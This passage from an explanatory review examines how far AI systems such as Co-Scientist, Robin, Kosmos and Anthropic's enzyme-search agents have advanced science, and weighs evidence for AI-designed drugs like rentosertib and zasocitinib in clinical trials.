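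Before publishing this, the researchers asked Co-Scientist how the DNA could have spread so widely. It returned five ranked explanations in two days, and the top one matched their finding. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had accessed his computer, which it had not. Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* quotes him as saying that his team deliberately chose a question it had already explored.

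This is a clever way to test a hypothesis generator, since checking an idea from scratch can take years. But the test used only one question, written by people who knew the answer, and even a careful description of a problem may hint at the solution. Most retellings also wrongly compare Co-Scientist's two days with the team's decade of research. Co-Scientist produced only an explanation, while the team also did the experiments that support it. If Penadés had received the idea at the start, he might have avoided years of wrong turns, but he would still have had to do those experiments.

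The other four explanations received less attention. In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) assessed all five and report that some opened new lines of research in their laboratories. Such an idea may be useful, but it remains in the backlog of unverified findings until the results come in.

### How new were these ideas?

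The dispute over the resistance result is about how much information Co-Scientist already had. It had been given the Imperial team's 2023 paper on how these pieces of DNA steal phage tails. The New Scientist article *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?* concluded that the system had all the information it needed and did not come up with an entirely new idea. Penadés agreed that the information was available: "Everything was already published, but in different bits." He saw putting the pieces together as the achievement, and said other AI systems had failed to do it, some even when given the paper containing the answer. He has received no funding from Google.

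The article also suggests that Co-Scientist may simply have overlooked a supposed restriction that had held the researchers back. In 2023 they believed that the DNA could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell, but they later discovered that it also picks up loose tails outside cells. Overlooking the restriction would still have helped the team, but it would be weaker evidence of good reasoning, because a system that overlooks restrictions will also propose many things that real restrictions rule out.

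In the liver study, Guan and colleagues write that nobody had previously considered vorinostat as a treatment for liver fibrosis, but they also cite earlier experiments in which it made the cells that cause scarring less active and reduced fibrosis in rodents. They call this evidence very limited, and Google DeepMind says that one of the two successful drugs had appeared in only "a handful of papers" on the disease. So the link between drug and disease was already in the literature. Co-Scientist picked it out from a large number of papers, and the laboratory tested it in human tissue.

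The wording of the Nature paper by Gottweis and colleagues became more cautious before publication. A heading in the author manuscript refers to "potentially novel and impactful results", but in the published version it refers only to "potentially impactful results". The published introduction still describes the liver targets as novel.

As with the safer projects in the Google survey, a positive result for an idea with earlier evidence is easier to trust but teaches scientists less. Google DeepMind describes a similar trade-off in the systems, which drift towards familiar ideas when developers tune them for caution and make more mistakes when tuned for originality. The leukaemia results fit this pattern, although the numbers are too small to prove anything. Three of the five ideas with earlier evidence succeeded, compared with one of three when the team insisted on new ideas.

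Co-Scientist is also limited because it relies on open-access papers and has little information about failed experiments, which few researchers publish. It may therefore recommend an idea that another laboratory has already tried without success.

### Robin and a drug for macular degeneration

Robin analyses the results of experiments and uses them to propose the next ones, a job that Co-Scientist left to people. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) used the system to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. It has two agents that search the literature and a third, Finch, that analyses data.

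Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten disease mechanisms that a laboratory could study. Its top choice involved a layer of cells at the back of the eye that swallows and digests worn-out material from the light-sensing cells. Robin suggested looking for drugs that make this layer swallow more. It then reviewed about 400 papers, proposed 30 existing drugs and ranked them by comparing them in pairs, much as Co-Scientist does.

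The team had taught the judge in these comparisons to imitate human experts, and on average about seven of its top ten drugs were also in the experts' top ten. But the experts' preferences were an unreliable standard. When shown the same pair again, the experts chose the same winner only 61% of the time, compared with 88% for the judge and the 50% expected from random choices. No laboratory result had shown that either the experts or the judge could pick drugs that work.

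The researchers tested the five top-ranked treatments, and one of them, Y-27632, increased swallowing. It belongs to a group of drugs called ROCK inhibitors, and earlier studies had found this effect. Robin then proposed more drugs, and the team tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan use to treat glaucoma. The total number of treatments tested is unclear, and readers need that number to work out how often Robin's suggestions succeed. FutureHouse's announcement gives ten treatments for the first round rather than five, and the list of doses in the preprint covers 20 in all.

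Robin had recommended feeding the cells labelled fragments of light-sensing cells, the material they clear away in the eye, but the researchers used particles made from *E. coli* bacteria because they had those available. These particles glow once a cell has swallowed them and moved them into its acidic digestive compartment. A drug that speeds up the uptake of bacterial particles may also speed up the clearing of worn-out eye material, but the original experiment did not test that.

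Finch calculated that ripasudil had increased swallowing 7.5-fold, but a human scientist who analysed the same data found a 1.75-fold increase. Ghareeb and colleagues describe only one difference in method, an extra correction for background light in the human analysis. They say that the background was minimal, so the gap remains unexplained. Such a disagreement would be easy to miss in the long reports that later systems such as Kosmos write from many analyses.

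The claim that ripasudil outperformed Y-27632 is also uncertain. The team tested ripasudil at 100 micromolar and Y-27632 at 20 micromolar, the highest dose it had found in the literature for each drug. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that a definitive comparison would require more doses and longer exposure.

Robin also suggested measuring gene activity in cells treated with Y-27632. The experiment showed a threefold rise in the activity of ABCA1, a gene that helps cells pump out fats. Ghareeb and colleagues consider ABCA1 a possible new drug target, but they say further work must rule out the possibility that its activity rises with any increase in swallowing.

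Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, say the project took two and a half months from first idea to paper submission. Nature published the work a year later. In an update to their post, they report that the published version confirms the work in cells taken from human retinas, which are closer to a patient's eye than the laboratory cell line used in the first experiments. It also includes a second candidate, KL001, an experimental drug that may act through the cells' daily rhythm and has never been given to humans.

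No one yet knows whether either drug slows the loss of sight. Nature Asia (2026) reports that the proposed treatments still need further preclinical tests and clinical trials. Ripasudil is for now a candidate with support from cell experiments, but in the summary of the 2025 preprint, the team wrote that it had identified "a novel treatment" for the disease.

Some have also called Robin's idea obvious. Researchers had previously suggested ROCK inhibitors for wet macular degeneration, a different form of the disease, and Robin's literature search had turned up a paper in which Y-27632 improved swallowing in human retinal cells. FutureHouse replied that, as far as it knew, nobody had proposed these drugs for the dry form. Andrew White, one of the project's leaders, told The Scientist in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that people who call the idea obvious in retrospect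 must find it believable. He also expects it to help patients whether or not it was obvious. He is right that a drug need not be surprising to help patients, but no trial has yet tested whether these drugs work for the dry form.

### Would the low-ranked ideas have done just as well?

In the leukaemia and eye experiments, researchers tested ideas from near the top of the lists and reported how many worked. They did not also test low-ranked ideas, the comparison that the reader of Blekhman's essay recommended, so three of five drugs from the bottom of the leukaemia list might also have worked.

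Suppose a laboratory tests ten drugs from the top of a ranked list and ten from the bottom, without telling the experimenters which are which. If six of the top ten work and two of the bottom ten do, the top group's success rate is three times as high, but with so few drugs, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six. With 30 drugs in each group and the same success rates, it would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred.

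The 30 drugs on Robin's list had already passed one selection, so even the lowest-ranked may be better than average. Testing random approved drugs alongside them would show whether the system as a whole is useful. Adding drugs that experts chose without AI would show whether it improves on current practice. The liver study began to do this with its two human picks. In the leukaemia study, the team could also have tested the five highest-ranked drugs alongside the five that the oncologists preferred.

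Laboratories may be reluctant to spend money on ideas they expect to fail, but the extra cost can be modest in a cell experiment. Robin's tests used 96-well plates, and 20 drugs in triplicate take up 60 wells, which leaves room for controls. The same comparison would cost far more in mice, and it would be unethical to give patients drugs that researchers expect not to work. Researchers will therefore mostly have to test the rankings in cells, where success is only a rough guide to what happens in a patient.

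The Imperial experiment suggests a way to test rankings without new laboratory work. Many research groups have finished but unpublished results. If 50 of them put their questions to an AI system before publication and reported every answer, including the wrong ones, scientists could count how often the correct explanation came first, came lower down or was missing. This count would be even more useful now that Google DeepMind (2026) has announced that it is opening Co-Scientist to individual researchers, many of whom will have to decide how many of its ranked ideas to test.

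## Kosmos and other analysis agents: auditing machine-written reports

Co-Scientist produces a ranked list of ideas, which a scientist can read in a few hours. Other AI agents also analyse data and write up the results, so the scientist has much more to check. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system and reports what experts found when they checked a sample of its statements. Most of the system's developers work at Edison Scientific, a San Francisco company that also employs several of the people who built Robin.

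### How Kosmos produces a report

A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a research goal, such as finding proteins that affect scarring in the heart. Kosmos then works in cycles for up to 12 hours, running up to ten tasks in each cycle. One kind of agent writes and runs code on the data, and another finds and reads papers. Kosmos adds a summary of each result to a shared record, which the developers call a world model, and uses that record to choose the next tasks. An agent can build on an analysis that another agent finished hours earlier.

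An average Kosmos run includes 166 data analyses and 36 literature searches. The agents write 42,000 lines of code, nearly ten times as much as Robin, and read 1,500 full papers. Kosmos then writes up its main discoveries in three or four reports. Each statement links to a paper or to a notebook, a file with an analysis's code and results. This makes claims much easier to trace than in the cancer papers from the replication project, which rarely came with public data.

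Kosmos cannot download public datasets to test its own findings, so people have to do that. It handles at most about five gigabytes of data and is poor at analysing images or raw DNA sequencing files. Scientists cannot step in during a run, and two runs on the same data may lead to different discoveries.

### What the experts found

Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative. They asked experts to mark each statement as supported or refuted, without showing them Kosmos's code or the papers it cited. The experts had to analyse the data or search the literature themselves, so they could not simply repeat a bug in Kosmos's code.

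| Type of statement | Accurate | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74–92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64–92% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36–77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71–86% |

The counts follow from the paper's percentages. The intervals show the range of true accuracy rates that fit each count, and the one for interpretations is very wide because the experts checked only 19. Even so, chance alone would produce a gap this large between analyses and interpretations only about one time in 50. All these calculations treat the statements as independent, but statements from the same report may share a mistake, so the real uncertainty is greater.

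An interpretation explains what results and published work mean when combined. Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos often treats statistically significant results as scientifically important, and their evaluators noticed that it tends to overstate its claims. In one run, Kosmos analyzed data on the brain chemistry of mice whose bodies had cooled into a state that protects the brain from injury. Its estimates for the 15 most affected substances matched the human researchers' almost perfectly. It then concluded that the cells were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA rather than making new ones. But the data included only the amount of each substance, and distinguishing recycling from new production requires measurements over time.

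The audit may slightly overstate how accurate the reports seem to an ordinary reader, because when an expert was unsure about an unclear statement, the team clarified it and asked for a definite verdict. The audit also did not assess whether Kosmos had chosen useful analyses. According to Mitchener and colleagues, Kosmos sometimes invents measures that are statistically sound but hard to interpret.

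### What a full check would cost

Mitchener and colleagues assume that an expert needs two hours for a data analysis and 15 minutes to read a paper. Redoing an average run would therefore take

166 × 2 + 1,500 × 0.25 = 332 + 375 = 707 hours,

or about four months at their figure of 174 working hours a month. They use this calculation to estimate how much human work a run replaces, but it is also the cost of repeating everything. A laboratory that ran Kosmos every night for a month would need about ten years of one person's time to redo the work.

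Seven academic groups that worked with Kosmos gave a higher estimate. On average, they thought its findings would have taken them about six months, though their answers varied widely. They had not done the work themselves, and people who already know an answer may find it hard to guess how long it would have taken to find.

Checking only the reported claims takes much less time. A typical discovery has about 25 claims based on eight or nine tasks. Redoing those tasks would take around 30 hours at the run's average of 3.5 hours per task, so three or four discoveries would take two to three weeks. Reading the linked notebooks is faster still, but a reader who follows someone else's code is more likely to accept its mistakes than one who starts from the data.

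The analyses that Kosmos leaves out of its reports also matter. If each of the 166 analyses tested for one effect that did not exist, with a 5% false-positive rate, about eight would give a positive result. If Kosmos reported only those eight, a person could repeat them on the same data and get the same false results.

A run on type 2 diabetes had this problem. Kosmos was trying to explain how a gene variant protects people from the disease, and it searched several databases for evidence that any of 12 proteins controlled five nearby genes. One protein, which controls two of the five, gave a p-value of 0.042, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. With 12 independent tests and no real effects, at least one result would fall below that threshold 46% of the time. Kosmos still built its explanation around this protein. The team found stronger evidence elsewhere that one of the five genes affects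 diabetes risk, but that doesn't show that the protein is responsible.

A checker therefore needs to see the failed analyses as well as the successful ones. Ahn's (2026) review of biomedical agents, *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, recommends logging each tool an agent uses, the settings it chooses and the sources it retrieves. It also discusses a proposal to publish a machine-readable record alongside each paper, partly because ordinary papers leave out failed experiments and rejected hypotheses.

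### When is it enough to check a sample?

A sample works well for measuring a system's general reliability. The sample of 102 statements is large enough to estimate Kosmos's overall accuracy to within about eight percentage points. A sample may also be enough for a scientist looking for ideas to follow up, since a false claim will waste some time but is unlikely to reach a patient.

Someone who wants to rely on a particular discovery needs to know which claims are false. At 79% accuracy, about five of its 25 claims will be false on average. A false interpretation can ruin the conclusion, though an error in a background sentence may do no harm. If one essential claim is false, a reader who checks five of the 25 at random has a 20% chance of finding it, and would need to check 20 to have an 80% chance.

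Readers can check a report more efficiently by starting from its conclusion and checking the claims it depends on. Suppose a conclusion requires four data analyses and one interpretation to be correct. At the accuracy rates from the audit, and assuming errors are independent, all five will be correct only about 31% of the time. Confirming one analysis raises this to 36%, but confirming the interpretation raises it to 53%. Readers should therefore check the interpretation first, although this usually requires the most expertise and may require a new experiment.

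People may not put their effort where it is most useful. Ahn cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those more confident in AI reported less critical thinking when using it. The survey cannot show that confidence caused the difference, but a reader who has just confirmed 20 correct statements could easily become less careful with the next five. Other AI agents can help by rerunning the analyses, but Mitchener and colleagues knew of no automated method that could reliably judge whether a claim was accurate, new and important.

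Kosmos is now a year old, and systems built on newer models probably make fewer mistakes. But even if only 5% of claims were false, a discovery with 25 claims would contain at least one false claim 72% of the time.

### A claimed discovery about heart scarring

One of the seven discoveries in the paper concerns SOD2, an enzyme that protects cells from harmful forms of oxygen. Kosmos concluded that higher levels of SOD2 in the blood may reduce scarring of the heart muscle, which contributes to heart failure. But the paper's heading calls SOD2 "a driver of myocardial fibrosis", which suggests it causes the scarring.

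Kosmos used Mendelian randomisation, which compares people who inherited gene variants that raise the level of a protein with people who did not. Because inheritance is largely random, the comparison works somewhat like a trial that assigned people to higher or lower levels at conception. The method assumes that the variants affect the heart only through that protein.

The calculation is convincing. Kosmos estimated an effect of −0.231, and a separate human analysis gave −0.258, where a negative number means less apparent scarring. In each analysis, 32 proteins passed the significance threshold, and 31 of them were the same. The SOD2 result is also far too strong to be explained by chance from testing many proteins. But both analyses used the same data, and the scientists had told Kosmos which statistical software to use. Their agreement is a successful reproduction, so it cannot reveal a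 problem in the data.

Several kinds of evidence are still missing:

- **A direct measure of scarring.** The data came from a heart scan whose readings also change when the tissue is swollen.
- **A replication in other people.** Mitchener and colleagues report no second group of patients in whom the link holds.
- **A supported mechanism.** Kosmos proposed that a gene variant disrupts a site where a small RNA molecule attaches, but the databases that predict such sites list none there.
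- **An experiment.** Most earlier evidence on SOD2 comes from its role inside the cells of mice, so it is unclear whether SOD2 in human blood protects the heart. Laboratory tests were under way when the paper appeared.
- **A treatment effect.** People who inherit slightly higher levels have them for life. Raising the level in a patient whose heart is already scarred may do nothing, and only a trial could find out.

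The step meant to test whether the same gene variant affects both SOD2 levels and the scan failed, partly because the data file had rounded many tiny p-values to zero. Kosmos used another method instead of repairing the step. That method strongly supported a shared variant, as did the human analysis. Earlier runs on differently prepared data had led to different results, which the paper does not show.

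The team did check another discovery against new data. Kosmos had found that in certain ageing neurons in mice, a family of genes that helps keep an "eat me" signal off the cell surface becomes less active. The researchers found the same pattern, though weaker, in another group's mouse data, and a similar one in brain tissue from people with Alzheimer's disease. This makes a fluke much less likely, but it is still only a pattern of gene activity, and nobody has shown that immune cells remove the neurons because of this signal.

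### OpenScientist and a test on other patients

The evaluation of OpenScientist, an open-source agent for analysing medical data, also included a second dataset. In their March preprint, *OpenScientist*, Roberts and colleagues (2026) asked experts in each field to judge the system's results in four clinical case studies.

According to a summary by Scripps AI Enablement, OpenScientist took 40 minutes to analyse signs of Alzheimer's disease in data from a community study, an analysis that had originally taken human scientists several weeks. The researchers had specified the analysis in advance, so the 40 minutes do not include deciding what to analyse, which can be the hardest part. The figure also excludes the time experts spent judging the result.

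The case study on multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, was a stronger test. OpenScientist proposed hypotheses about how the disease progresses, and they held in a separate group of 162 patients. The researchers also gave the system a randomised dataset as a control, and it correctly rejected the patterns there. This control is useful because an agent that runs enough analyses can find something that looks interesting in almost any dataset, but a single control doesn't establish how often the system would report false patterns. Repeating the test on 100 randomised datasets would give a false-positive rate and require little more than computer time.

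The check on 162 patients did not require a long wait because their data already existed. Recruiting new patients and following their disease could have taken years. Using existing data also limits what the check can show. A marker may predict decline in both groups of patients without causing it, and a drug that changed the marker would then not help them.

Checking is faster still for tasks with known answers. Epocrates' *Stanford open-source AI agent runs biomedical lab research* (2026) reports that Biomni, an open-source agent from Stanford, took on more than 400 research tasks and reached expert-level accuracy in minutes on those with a benchmark. These scores help a scientist decide whether to use the agent, but they don't show whether its answer to a new question is right. Ahn concludes that many claims about discovery agents still rest on preprints, narrow benchmarks or demonstrations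 in a single field.

### Anthropic's search with 950 agents

Anthropic's September 2026 search for new enzymes used far more agents and data than a Kosmos run, but left people with only 19 reports to read. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe how agents running Claude Mythos 5 searched a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins. The agents were looking for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

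For each task, one agent planned and did the work and a second reviewed it. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports that the search took 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions, without human input. The agents found about 200,000 groups of reverse transcriptases and scored 3,564 families of genes that might work with them before choosing the 19 cases for human review. This selection saved people a great deal of reading, but nobody knows how many interesting systems the agents missed. Experts could estimate the number by examining a random sample of the rejected families.

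The best-known result came from a side investigation. While reading the DNA next to an unusual enzyme, an agent noticed that a stretch of sequence kept recurring. After working out how many copies there were, it checked whether any known system or published paper matched what it had found. The enzyme, a partner gene and the row of repeats make up a system that Anthropic calls ART, short for array-associated reverse transcriptases. ART occurs in unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. Its layout resembles that of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool, but it lacks the genes that normally accompany CRISPR.

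| Claim about ART | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| A row of 3 to 21 repeats lies beside the enzyme's gene | Visible in the DNA sequence |
| The row produces separate short RNAs | Anthropic's laboratory tests, and published data from an infected bacterium |
| The enzyme is active | Not yet shown |
| The enzyme works on those RNAs | Not yet shown |
| The system helps the virus in some way | Function unknown |
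| Nobody had found the system before | No known publication, but other scientists say they knew of it |

The first claim is quick to check because anyone with the sequence can count the repeats. The others require laboratory work, which Anthropic's human scientists did. Anthropic formed the research group in spring 2026 and announced the result on 23 September, according to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). All the work therefore fitted into roughly half a year, and the search took less than a day.

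The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and its six authors all work for Anthropic. The company asked Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, to read it. He called the finding "genuinely intriguing" and said it deserved further investigation, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports. An expert reading can catch errors of reasoning but not show whether the enzyme works.

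### Is it a discovery?

Some biologists think Anthropic used the word "discovery" too early. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, the Japanese version of an article by James O'Donnell, describes a widely shared post by a biologist. He argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. Eli Lilly's chairman and chief executive endorsed the post.

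Anthropic points out that CRISPR began as an unusual repeat that someone noticed in bacterial DNA. That is a good reason to investigate ART, but many odd patterns never lead to anything useful, and people remember the few that do. ART is a finding about how some viral DNA is arranged, and the idea that it could become a gene-editing tool is still a hypothesis.

It is also unclear how much of the work Claude did alone. According to Anthropic's announcement, its scientists contributed only the first prompt and the laboratory work. But Bot Mutiny notes that the technical report describes a second phase, in which the scientists directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". Bassi considers the work a major advance because the AI did it mostly on its own. That judgement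 is reasonable for the first phase, in which an agent noticed something nobody had told it to look for.

The dispute over who came first is harder to settle. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, the Copenhagen biologist who objected, first encountered the enzymes in 2022, and his team nicknamed them "jumbotrons". He told the New York Times that the team had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published its work but had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that many researchers knew of these systems. Amodei acknowledged that a Stanford team had earlier found a system similar in some ways.

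Mestre worries that Anthropic used his team's conversations to train later models. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on user transcripts and that its biologists have no access to them. Yoon and colleagues offer some evidence that Claude found the repeats by itself. The session transcripts show an agent examining the DNA directly, and Yoon's team traced its response to internal signals in the model that react to repeated sequences. This explains how Claude could have noticed the pattern without already knowing about it, but it doesn't rule out that earlier knowledge made the agent more likely to look there or to consider the pattern important.

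Dated laboratory notes could show when Mestre's team first saw the repeats, but checking what was in Claude's training data would require access to Anthropic's records. Mestre has stopped using Claude, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026).

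## Rentosertib and other AI-designed drugs in clinical trials

Only trials in patients can show whether a drug works. An AI-designed drug is one for which AI largely chose the target in the body, the molecule or both, though companies and researchers define the term differently. Rentosertib, a pill from the Hong Kong-listed company Insilico Medicine, meets even a strict definition because AI chose both the target and the molecule.

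### Rentosertib's route to Phase III

Insilico Medicine developed rentosertib for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which the lungs scar and stiffen for no known reason. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis. Insilico's target-finding software combined data from scarred tissue with published papers, patents and evidence on ageing (Insilico Medicine, 2026). It ranked TNIK first among the kinases, a large family of signalling enzymes. Researchers had previously studied TNIK mainly as a cancer drug target. A second program then generated molecules to block TNIK, and chemists made and tested a selection.

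According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the project took roughly 18 months to go from the target to a molecule worth preparing for human trials. A Phase I trial in 78 healthy people then found no safety problem that would stop development, and a separate Phase I trial in China gave similar results. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* reports that the first human test came 30 months after the project started. The later dates in the table come from that account and from AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

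| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From target to chosen molecule | Before the trials | About 18 months |
| From chosen molecule to first human test | Before the trials | About 12 months |
| Phase IIa, a small early Phase II trial | June 2023 to August 2024 | 14 months |
| Gap between the two trials | August 2024 to September 2026 | 25 months |
| Phase III, up to the main results | September 2026 to October 2029 (expected) | 37 months |

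AI shortened the first stage, choosing a molecule. Insilico says that other companies usually need two and a half to four years for this, so its software saved one to two and a half years. Both the saving and the comparison are the company's own figures, and its chief executive has elsewhere given the usual time as four and a half years. Even the largest of these savings is much shorter than the six years and four months between the first patient in Phase IIa and the expected Phase III results. Finding the molecule in a day would have saved Insilico only another year and a half.

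The gap between the trials lasted longer than the design work. Such gaps are common, and the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that they grew by three months across the industry in 2025.

Insilico announced Phase III on 7 July 2026, and the first patient took the drug in September. The trial will compare rentosertib with a placebo in about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres, with each patient treated for a year. Recruitment accounts for much of the trial's length. In Phase IIa, 22 sites needed nine months to find 71 patients. At that pace, 47 sites would need 19 months to find 320, and the last patient would finish treatment in spring 2029. A lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase III if all goes well, but three years would be slightly before the main results are expected.

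### What 71 patients can and cannot show

The Phase IIa trial randomly assigned patients to one of three doses (18 patients each) or a placebo (17 patients) for 12 weeks. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what. The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath, which usually falls as the disease progresses.

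| Group | Average change in lung capacity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 60 mg once a day | +98.4 mL | +10.9 to +185.9 mL |
| Placebo | −20.3 mL | −116.1 to +75.6 mL |

An increase would be remarkable, because the two standard drugs, nintedanib and pirfenidone, only slow the decline. The interval for the top dose lies entirely above zero, but it reflects change from patients' own earlier measurements, and judging the drug requires comparing the top-dose and placebo groups. The difference between them is about 119 mL, and combining their intervals gives a rough range from −10 to +250 mL. The results are therefore consistent with a large benefit or none.

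Measurements of lung capacity are imprecise because they depend on how hard the patient blows. In two patients, one on placebo and one on the lowest dose, the measurement changed by more than 600 mL between the screening visit and the start of treatment, about five times the difference between the groups. Insilico sensibly repeated the analysis without these two patients, but smaller errors of the same kind probably affected other patients' measurements.

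Some other evidence supports a real effect. Lung capacity improved more at higher doses, which would be less likely if the top-dose group's improvement were due to chance. A blood marker related to collagen, the main material in scars, fell most in the top-dose group and tended to fall further in patients whose lungs improved. These measurements were exploratory, so they support running a larger trial more than they support prescribing the drug.

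IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by a consultancy, reports an even larger gain at the top dose, 187.8 mL, among patients not taking a standard drug. Only about half the patients in the trial were in this group, so the figure probably comes from around nine people. Insilico says the subgroups were too small and need further testing.

The published descriptions of the drug's safety sound more reassuring than the dropout figures. PUMCH's *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a statement from the Beijing hospital that led the trial, calls the drug well tolerated. It lists mild to moderate diarrhoea and abnormal liver tests as the most common side effects, each in 14.8% of patients, and says that all side effects went away after patients stopped taking the drug. But IntuitionLabs reports that seven patients, four of whom were also taking nintedanib,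 quit because of liver problems. In the top-dose group, 12 of 18 patients (67%) completed treatment, compared with 15 of 17 (88%) on placebo, a gap that chance could explain.

Dropouts also make the lung results less certain. In one analysis, Insilico filled in missing measurements by assuming that patients who left would have done about as well as similar patients who stayed. If those who left were doing worse in ways the researchers had not recorded, the analysis would make the drug look better than it is.

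Rare harms are even harder to detect. If a side effect harms one patient in 50, there is about a one in three chance that none of the 54 people who took rentosertib would have had it. If half of the 320 patients in Phase III take the drug, that chance will fall to about 4%.

Another lung-fibrosis drug, Pliant Therapeutics' bexotegrast, shows why a longer trial is necessary. It also did well over 12 weeks. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a review, describes a Phase II trial in which bexotegrast slowed the loss of lung capacity, more so at higher doses, and reduced a scan signal for collagen by 20%. In the next, larger trial, patients on the drug had more problems related to their lung disease than those on placebo. Fierce Biotech's *Pliant discontinues late-stage lung disease trial for lead asset after safety review* reports that the company stopped the trial even though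 early data again showed a benefit for lung capacity. Rentosertib works differently and may well do better, but its 12-week results could not have revealed such a problem.

Phase III will measure the benefit much more precisely. If half the patients take rentosertib and lung capacity varies as much as it did in Phase IIa, the margin of error on the difference will shrink from about 130 mL to 40 mL. The margin will probably be somewhat wider, since patients' lungs change by different amounts over a year. All the centres are in China, so the results will be less informative about patients elsewhere. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists a similar 12-week Phase IIa trial planned for 60 patients in the United States.

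### Zasocitinib and the dispute over its label

Zasocitinib is closer to approval than rentosertib and has far stronger evidence. The Japanese company Takeda is developing the pill for plaque psoriasis, a disease that causes itchy, scaly patches of skin. In two Phase III trials, 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. Large trials are also easier to run for psoriasis, which affects an estimated 64 million people, according to *Takeda’s zasocitinib shows high rates of skin clearance* (Everson, 2026). Insilico puts the number with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis at just over three million.

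Takeda also tested zasocitinib against existing treatments, a more useful comparison for doctors than one with a placebo. In June 2026 it announced that the drug had beaten Sotyktu, a Bristol Myers Squibb pill that blocks the same enzyme, TYK2. The company gave few details at the time, as Gardner (2026) noted in *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*, but it presented fuller results in September. After 16 weeks, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on Sotyktu, according to Campbell (2026) in *EADV 2026*. Zasocitinib had earlier beaten another approved pill, Amgen's Otezla.

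The US drug regulator, the FDA, has given Takeda's application for its psoriasis drug a priority review. It should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). The article also reports that the Phase III results cover nearly 3,000 patients.

If zasocitinib counts as AI-designed, approval would make it the first such drug on the US market. Nimbus Therapeutics identified it in 2020, using physics-based simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. AIAIAI.FYI quotes Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, as saying he would not call it the first AI-approved drug, and notes that its target was already known.

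Tummino has a good case, because simulating how a molecule fits into a protein is an older technique than the generative AI that designed rentosertib and relies on physical laws as well as patterns in data. A looser definition would still include zasocitinib, since machine learning helped select the molecule. Either way, the drug is good evidence that computers can help chemists find a better molecule for a known target. It provides almost no evidence about whether AI can find new targets, because Sotyktu had already shown that blocking TYK2 treats psoriasis.

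AI could have its first approved drug within months if zasocitinib counts as an AI drug, but otherwise probably not until at least 2029. The tracker's other Phase III candidate, GB-0895, is an asthma antibody that Generate Biomedicines optimised with AI. Like zasocitinib, it acts on a known target. Its main results are due in late 2028 or early 2029. Even zasocitinib will have taken about seven years to get from a compound to an FDA decision.

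### How many AI-designed drugs succeed?

Trial registries do not record whether AI helped design a drug, so anyone counting these drugs must choose a definition. *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, an analysis by Haque, Sai-Palm and colleagues for the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO), used a broad one. IntuitionLabs reports that they counted 117 AI-enabled drugs from 63 companies that had entered human trials by December 2025. Of these, 60 had completed Phase I and eight had completed Phase II. IntuitionLabs also cites another tracker that counted more than 173 AI-designed programmes in early 2026.

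The count of eight out of 117 shows how little evidence exists on whether these drugs work. It is not a success rate, because a drug can complete Phase II and fail, and many of the others entered trials too recently to have finished. Haque and colleagues also found that companies took a median of six and a half years from their founding to their first Phase I trial, far longer than rentosertib's 30 months. Unlike the rentosertib figure, the company figure includes the time a new company needs to build its software and laboratory, so it gives a better idea of how long investors wait.

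*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) contains the best-known success rates. Its authors, researchers at Boston Consulting Group, estimated that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in Phase I and about 40% in Phase II. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports similar figures from PitchBook, which collects investment data, and compares them with industry averages. Roland (2026) provides more recent figures in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, comparing AI-enabled programmes at small companies with other programmes at similar companies.

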